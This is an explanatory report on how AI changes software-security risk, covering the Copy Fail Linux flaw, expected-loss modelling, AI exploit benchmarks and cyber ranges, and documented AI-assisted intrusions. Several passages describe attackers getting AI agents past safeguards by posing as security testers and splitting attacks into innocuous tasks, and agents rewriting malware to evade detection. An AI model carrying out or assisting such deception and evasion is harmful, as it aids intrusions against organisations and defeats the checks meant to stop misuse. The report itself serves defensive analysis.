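# How advancing AI changes the priority of software security and cyber risk

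## What is being decided, and the terms the decision needs

Software security is the work of keeping computer programs from doing things their owners never intended. Almost every program contains flaws, and some let an outsider read private records, lock a hospital's files or stop a machine. Finding and exploiting such a flaw once took expertise few people had. AI systems now do much of that work quickly and cheaply, for people who want to break into computers and for people who want to repair them. So people who never used to think about software security, from water managers to charitable foundations, now have to decide how much priority it deserves. To do that, they need to know what happens to a flaw from the day someone writes it to the day it is removed from the last machine.

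### One flaw, from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 a developer changed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to speed up one of its encryption routines. The change contained a mistake, later named Copy Fail. UCLA's security notice *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) describes how someone with an ordinary user account can exploit it by writing their own data into the computer's in-memory copy of a trusted program. The next time the machine runs that program, it runs the attacker's version, and the attacker gains complete control. The file on the disk never changes, so an investigator who examines the disk afterwards may find nothing wrong.

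A mistake like this, which lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend, is called a vulnerability, or flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook for people who report and repair flaws, divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Copy Fail was in the code for about nine years before its first known discovery.

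Anyone can read the Linux code, so during those years anyone with enough skill could have found the flaw, and people had different reasons to look. The kernel's developers gain a safer product. An independent researcher gains a reputation and sometimes a bounty. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, and his *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) explains that the project offered money so that people would spend time and energy looking for flaws in it. A criminal gains a way in, to use or to sell. An intelligence service gains a way into other countries' computers until someone repairs the flaw, but its government is in an awkward position because computers at home have the same flaw. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a growing tension between these offensive and defensive interests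 as both the United States and China acquire AI that discovers flaws.

Nobody can rule out that one of these people found Copy Fail early and kept quiet. CERT/CC warns that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. AI makes that more likely because people run the same tools on the same code, and Stenberg now receives duplicate reports as a result.

The finder who came forward was Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori. He had an idea about where to look, and an AI tool then searched all of the kernel's encryption code in about an hour. The Linux security team received the report on 23 March 2026. Lee and a small group of developers then kept the flaw secret while they worked on a fix. This period of secrecy is called an embargo, and a leak becomes more likely as the embargo includes more people and lasts longer.

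On 1 April, nine days after the report, the developers had a patch, which is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Because Linux is open, the patch was public four weeks before anyone announced what it was for. A patch gives a careful reader a good idea of what was wrong with the old code, so a new kind of finder could now compare the two versions and work backwards to an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. This used to be specialist work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents (models that take actions on computers over many steps with little human direction) can now turn public clues into working exploits. If he is right, an embargo on an open project protects much less than it did.

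After Theori published the flaw on 29 April, attackers no longer needed the skill to find it themselves. According to UCLA, a reliable exploit was on the internet within 24 hours, and the first reports of attacks had come in by 30 April. The next day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws under active attack.

The remaining step is deployment, because a fix in the kernel's source code protects no machine until it is installed. Distributors such as Ubuntu and Red Hat first have to package the fix, and some had only a workaround when the flaw became public. Each administrator then has to install the update and, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advises, restart the machine. CyberInsider (2026) reported that CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May and could only urge everyone else to act quickly.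 The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation on a given machine. An agency that installed the patch on the last day allowed had a patch gap of 44 days, and the flaw was public for the last 16 of them. A town water company had no deadline, so its patch gap could be longer.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has published a fix. The reported attacks on Copy Fail do not make it a zero-day by this definition, since the patch was four weeks old. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term more loosely for any flaw the developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has attacked it, so its thousands of "zero-days" are discoveries, not attacks.

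Attacks that precede the patch have become common. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from patch to exploitation as 63 days in 2018. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average. This average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few exploited in secret for months would lower it considerably, so the typical flaw is not necessarily attacked a week before its patch. The figure also draws on investigations from 2025, before the strongest of today's models existed. Still, it shows that faster patching helps but cannot be the whole defence.

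### Three meanings of priority

People who say that software security "should be a higher priority" may mean that the problem has grown, so that losses next year will exceed last year's. They may mean that it outranks other problems, such as pandemics or loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them in ways those people cannot readily stop. Or they may mean that the next million dollars, or the next year of someone's work, would do more good here than anywhere else.

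Showing that one of these claims is true is usually not enough to establish another. A small problem can double and still be small. A huge problem can already receive so much money that a little more changes nothing, or it can be one that nobody knows how to reduce. The value of the next dollar depends a great deal on neglectedness, meaning how little money and work a problem already receives for its size.

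*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that an AI model had found. The bank's problem has clearly grown, and an attack that stopped its payments would be a national event, but a charity that paid for one more contractor would achieve next to nothing. A trailing-edge organisation is one with old software and few or no security staff. Its losses hardly affect any national total, yet one competent person might remove most of its risk in a month.

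Different decision-makers also need different answers. A software maker mostly needs to know whether the problem has grown, because it is deciding how many engineers to move from new features to repairs and how often to ship those repairs. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved to a two-week update cycle in September because the problem had grown. A water utility has a narrower choice, between a security upgrade and a new pump. It also risks more than its data, because water, power, hospitals and payments are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure endangers a population. Many of these services depend on operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and turbines.

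Governments have to rank the problem against everything else they do, and they have powers no one else has. They can order agencies to patch, decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, and set up shared institutions. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, describes one such institution, a US clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which was created under an executive order to help government and industry cope with the volume of flaws that AI finds.

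An AI developer has to choose who may use a frontier model, one of the most capable models at the time. The developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

A charitable funder's decision depends almost entirely on how much good the next dollar would do, and growth matters only as evidence about that. Someone choosing a career faces the same question about years of work, but also has to consider whether the work suits them and who would do the job if they didn't.

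### The basic sum

All of these people need some way to put a size on the risk. The usual one is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. To find what AI adds, they work out the sum with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences over all types of attack.

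The difference comes from uplift, what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split it according to the part of the sum that moves:

- An agent that carries out an intrusion with little supervision raises the number of attempts, because each one costs less labour and people without skills can join in. This is volume uplift.
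- A model that finds flaws, turns patches into exploits or writes convincing fraudulent emails raises the chance of success (efficacy uplift). In a defender's hands the flaw-finding model lowers it, provided that somebody installs the repairs.
- A model that helps attackers reach larger and better-defended victims raises the harm per success. They call this target uplift. AI that spots an intruder early pushes the same factor down.

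Every figure in this example is invented. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of small firms, and each success costs $100,000. To succeed, an attacker has to get in and then reach something valuable. Fraudulent emails alone would work one time in ten, and unpatched flaws alone one time in nine. Either is enough to get in, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (9/10 × 8/9), or 20%. One intruder in ten then reaches something valuable, so the overall chance that an attempt succeeds is 2%.

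| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 1,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Attackers use AI | 2,000 | 3% | $100,000 | $6 million |
| Defenders also use AI | 2,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $2 million |
| A rare attack on a power company | 10 | 0.1% | $200 million | $2 million |

When the attackers get AI, they try twice as often, and each attempt through an unpatched flaw is twice as likely to succeed. The overall chance of a break-in rises to 3%, and the loss triples. Suppose the firms then use AI to find and patch every flaw. The chance falls only to 1%, because the emails still work. The firms then lose the same amount as they did at the start, even though attacks have doubled.

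The power company has the same expected loss as the small firms, but its problem is quite different because nothing happens to it in 99 years out of 100. Anyone who looks only at the last column or judges the danger by recent losses will miss this.

Real figures are much harder to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes spending on defence, so a bank that hires 1,000 contractors raises it even if no attack succeeds. It leaves out stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which is best read as a lower bound. The range is so wide that AI could add tens of billions of dollars of harm in a year without anyone being able to see it in the total, so other evidence is needed to judge whether the problem has grown.

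Murray and colleagues tried to calculate the sum for nine kinds of attack and found no single factor that drove the added risk in all of them. They call their numbers illustrative and advise against using the exact values for decisions. That caution is justified because human experts made estimates for only one of the nine, and language models simulated the experts for the rest. When both did the same exercise, the humans sometimes estimated increases more than ten times larger than the models did.

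### From 2025 to late 2026

In 2025 attackers used AI mostly as an assistant, and defenders found it mostly a nuisance. Stenberg's curl project received large numbers of AI-written reports about nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened, and it stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. The reports have since become good, but they still arrive in large numbers, and Stenberg says each one takes hours or days to assess.

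The public turning point came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, but gave large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. It also provided up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it opened its most capable models to a wider set of vetted security professionals.

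Copy Fail became public three weeks after the April announcement. On 1 May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The surge followed. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July, and by 13 November the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler. These figures count discoveries, and each flaw that is found and fixed is one fewer for attackers to use. But attackers have sped up too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

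All this could shift the offence–defence balance, which is the resources attackers need to succeed compared with those defenders need to stop them. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). An attacker needs only one way in, and AI shortens most of the steps towards it. Defenders have to cover every way in, and much of their work is coordination between teams, which AI shortens less. The National Academies add that defenders must install patches carefully to avoid unintended consequences. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, which Hendrix and Faler see as a sign that rushed patching is breaking systems. A utility now runs a real risk whether it installs a patch tonight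 or tests it for a week first.

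## Testing how well AI systems find and exploit flaws

The discovery of Copy Fail shows that a researcher with an AI tool can find a serious flaw in about an hour. How often such searches succeed is harder to tell, because people rarely publish the ones that find nothing. To measure the success rate, testers give many models the same tasks under the same conditions and count the failures too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, both government bodies, do much of this work. Universities, security firms and AI developers also run tests.

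### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a hacking exercise called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a small system that has a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model had solved before April 2025. Each exercise tests a narrow skill in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can link dozens of steps in an attack on a real network. The exercises also guarantee that there is a weakness to find, which a real attacker can't count on.

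In the second kind of test, the model is given a known flaw and must write a working exploit for it. *ExploitBench* (2026), built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it starts with about what an attacker had on the day the Copy Fail patch appeared. A program then checks 16 milestones, which range from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command. The score is the average share of milestones reached. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The best public models it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.7% and 38.1%.

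*ExploitGym* is broader and gives no partial credit. It has 898 real flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and the model must use each one to run code it has no permission to run. Mythos Preview managed this for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was only a few months older. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find the flaw, get the exploit to a victim or do something with it once there.

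The third kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A range tests whether a model can keep a long operation going, but this one starts with the attacker already inside the network. It also has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

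Finding unknown flaws in ordinary software is the hardest skill to score, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. The security firm Irregular gets around this by giving models current, off-the-shelf products, with no planted flaws, and a goal that a tester can verify. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model found several unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It solved none of the challenges in the top "Elite" group.

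### The newest results

AISI's first figures for Mythos Preview were soon out of date. In its later tests, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, built around industrial equipment, that no earlier model had completed. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and achieved full code execution on about 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws.

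OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which left the benchmark with no room to measure further progress as of September. The flaws in it were old enough that write-ups of them could have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and exploited two unreported V8 flaws. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level.

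AISI had also built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), which also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

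| Simulated network | Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11, with a 12th run halted by an unrelated fault |
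| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the newer models' success came from something about the models themselves and not just from the setup error.

Anthropic's latest models are missing from that table because AISI ran only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws than its predecessor. We can't tell whether it would beat GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two models' results come from different tests.

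AISI has also tried to measure the pace of all this. It estimates how long each of its exercises would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could manage tasks of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. An estimate made three months earlier had put the doubling time at 8 months. If $d$ is the doubling time in months, a year's growth is

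$$2^{12/d}$$

so the revision took the yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of nearly 6.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI can't say by how much because it had too few hard exercises. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had timed people on little more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 4.7-month doubling time. The direction is hard to doubt, though, because AISI derives a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from separate work on software tasks by the evaluator METR.

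### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in finding and exploiting flaws and did not release the model to the public. Some people suspected this was marketing. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an early reader who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in its discoveries. The sceptics had a better argument a few weeks later, when Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on AISI's range and better on some of the set exercises. GPT-5.5 was on general release, and no wave of disasters had followed.

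Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (range 1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI found two reasons why GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had looked so similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and many of the tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. CAISI's results add a third reason, which is that the ranking depends on the task. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6% on a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, but lost to it by more than 16 points on ExploitBench. The sceptics were therefore right about set exercises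 but not about exploits. Their argument from the absence of disasters is weak, because the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards and only a few weeks have passed.

The claim about finding flaws is much harder to settle. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. These increases don't prove that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, because the credits that came with Project Glasswing meant organisations were suddenly searching a great deal of code. An older model might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The curl project comes closest to a fair test, because its developers had already checked the code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

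*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) includes a comparison group, which Epoch AI lacked. Firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The rise is therefore unlikely to have been a coincidental worldwide increase. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model's skill from the effect of the money and attention that came with it.

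Chauvin, a co-author of the Epoch AI review, argues in a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, that many of the flaws were easy to spot and that nobody had looked at most of this code before. He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responds to the charge that his own video about the model was too alarmist, and puts himself at 50/50 on it.

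I think Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up, but its claim about discovery remains unproven. A software maker with many new reports needn't care whether older models could have found the same flaws, because the flaws are real either way. The question matters more to anyone who hopes to keep flaws from attackers by restricting the best model. If older models could have found most of them, the restriction protects less than it appears to.

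### How scores mislead

ExploitBench scores are averages of partial credit, so a score of 57.2% does not mean that a model exploited 57% of the flaws. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July, scored 32% without achieving code execution on any flaw. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws.

Even that number depends on the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws in the standard set-up, and 21 when the testers also counted runs in which the scaffold automatically prompted it to keep going. GPT-5.5's results varied more. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that it averaged 4.30 and 5.51 of 16 milestones in two set-ups, or 27% and 34%. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark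 with its own software and got 41%. The difference between the lowest and highest of these three scores, all on the same 41 flaws, is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's results.

Small samples also make success rates uncertain. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Axios reported 2 successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones and AISI later reported 3, but with so few runs the difference is unimportant. Twelve successes in twelve runs is far more informative, because a model that succeeded only half the time would do that in about one of every 4,000 sets of twelve runs.

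Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, or 17%. But the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of those flaws probably allow code execution, and counting only those would raise the success rate to about 27%. Cheng and colleagues add that the model captured the flag 226 times, but the benchmark's rules count 69 of those cases as failures because the model didn't use the assigned flaw. Those exploits would still serve an attacker's purpose. However, the testers had switched off some standard protections for these runs, which made exploitation easier than it would be on a well-configured machine.

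Benchmark scores also don't show what an attack costs unless that is reported separately. *ExploitBench* limited each run by number of turns because a limit on cost would have mixed up a model's ability with its developer's pricing. That is sensible for comparing models, but cost matters to an attacker. According to a summary of the *ExploitBench* results, a typical full exploit by Mythos Preview cost about $220, and the cheapest by any model cost $14. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use. The $220 covers only a successful run, and someone who tries many flaws also pays for the failures, but the gap between cost and reward is still very wide.

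The budget for a test also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A model that fails such a test might have succeeded with a larger budget.

Most published scores describe models that the public can't use. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. CAISI switched off the outer layer, which screens requests and answers, but left the model's trained tendency to refuse in place. Switching off safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account would face them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The protection this gives depends on how many times someone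 can try before OpenAI notices. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Both can be true if most of the requests it used to block were harmless.

Few results compare AI systems with people. CAISI's results rank models against each other with no figure for people, so a reader can't tell whether an expert would have scored 30% or 90%. The comparisons that exist are mostly anecdotes. Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had once discussed a way to exploit one of the 41 flaws with another specialist, and they dropped it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried it out cleanly. Experts also misjudge what a model will find difficult. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled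 "Hard" but only 30% of those labelled "Medium".

The most serious gap in these test ranges is the lack of defenders. A security team that notices an intruder at step 5 can disconnect the machine and prevent the other 27 steps. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in nearly everything Irregular measured, but it scored 52% on evading detection, compared with its predecessor's 51%. The recent gains may therefore be largest in the skills that raise scores on an undefended range. AISI has said that it will add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges.

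### From a score to a risk

After the first Mythos Preview runs, AISI said the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it access. Each qualification reflects a condition of the test. The phrase "weakly defended" needs revising after Zero Energy, because that network had a sound design and no planted way in, although nobody was monitoring it.

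Test results show the minimum a model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. The version of Mythos Preview that failed on the industrial range did so after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and the next version got through. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but this result covers only September's model on one firm's challenges. OpenAI's specialists, working with the same model, reported a complete attack on a hardened browser.

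In the previous section's sum, $N \times P \times h$, these tests help estimate almost only $P$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and usually just one part of it. They don't measure how many people will make the attempt, how much the victim will lose from each success, or uplift. A jump from 40% to 100% on an exploit benchmark could leave losses almost unchanged if criminals were already getting in through stolen passwords.

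The results also apply more to some organisations than to others. A bank has people watching its network day and night, so the takeover of an unwatched network is weak evidence about its own risk. A town water company may have nobody watching, which makes Zero Energy a more realistic test for it, though its network has probably never had the design review that Zero Energy had. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, which the water company has more reason to do than the bank.

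## Judging how much AI adds to real attacks

A model that can take over an unwatched network gives attackers no advantage if they could have got in just as easily without it. If a gang uses AI to break into ten firms and would have broken into eight anyway, the uplift is two break-ins, even if the AI did all the work in all ten.

Investigators cannot observe what an attacker would have done without AI, so they have to estimate it from what the attacker managed before, what similar attackers manage unaided, and which parts of the work people still did. Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

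AI could add to attacks in three ways. It could let people with little skill carry out attacks that used to be beyond them. It could let skilled attackers handle more targets at once, and so reach victims they used to ignore. Or it could let the best attackers do things that nobody could do before, the threat that banks and defence ministries have most reason to fear.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

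In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state.

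People chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved the important steps, such as starting an exploit or deciding what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

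Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. That is a share of labour, and it is easy to mistake for uplift. If AI does a share $s$ of the work, and people's time is the only thing limiting the group, the same people can run

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many operations, which comes to between five and ten times. The real gain was probably smaller. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Some of its work may also have been searching that a human team would have skipped.

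Without AI, this group could probably still have broken into a handful of organisations, given more people or more time. It had plenty of resources and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. So the campaign is good evidence that AI lets skilled attackers do more at once. Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to do the same, but a campaign by a well-funded state group can't show that.

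### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's 2026 cases include a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, the hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds break-ins. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from at least eight of them. AI agents set up the fraudulent emails, moved through some of the victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. People chose the individual targets and adjusted the automated workflows when needed.

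This group would almost certainly have spied on the same kinds of ministries without AI, but AI changed how it responded to being caught. When a security product recognised one of its programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, and Anthropic argues that AI can now, at least in theory, eliminate that advantage. Anthropic gives no before-and-after timings, so the size of the attackers' gain is unknown.

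The case that AI made an attacker more capable is stronger for a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties, media and think-tanks in the spring. This one person targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14, and ran the campaign for a month using AI access stolen from paying customers. Claude helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement in tens of millions of rows of stolen records.

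Anthropic says a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody has published what this person could do without AI. AI added ten break-ins if this person could have managed four without it, and all fourteen if they could have managed none. The search engine is perhaps better evidence of AI's contribution, because building it took a lot of ordinary programming, which AI plainly speeds up.

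A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations came closest to showing a new ability. Two of its operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Their AI agents examined the software of network devices around the clock and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. The group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. Expert teams have found flaws like these for decades, but the speed at which such a small group found them is new.

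Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely novel technique. So there is no evidence yet that AI lets the best attackers do what was previously impossible, though such an operation would also be the hardest to catch. All these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the cases don't show how much Mythos-class models help attackers.

### What governments and other investigators have seen

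Anthropic has data only on its own models, and only on the users it catches misusing them. For a while, little other evidence was available. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of AI use in real attacks had grown, relying on analyses by AI companies.

Governments have since confirmed cases. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland counted five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The NCSC attributes much of the rise to free attack frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through an intrusion. The most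 prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

The NCSC's description of these attacks fits Anthropic's. None of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so anyone monitoring for attacks can easily detect them.

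Criminals have taken up the same methods. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes gangs that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with people approving the AI's steps. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that an attacker planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes during an intrusion at an internet provider, which Microsoft linked to a framework called CyberStrikeAI. An ordinary script can work that quickly once somebody has worked out how to get in, so the time saved in working that out would be a better measure of how much AI adds.

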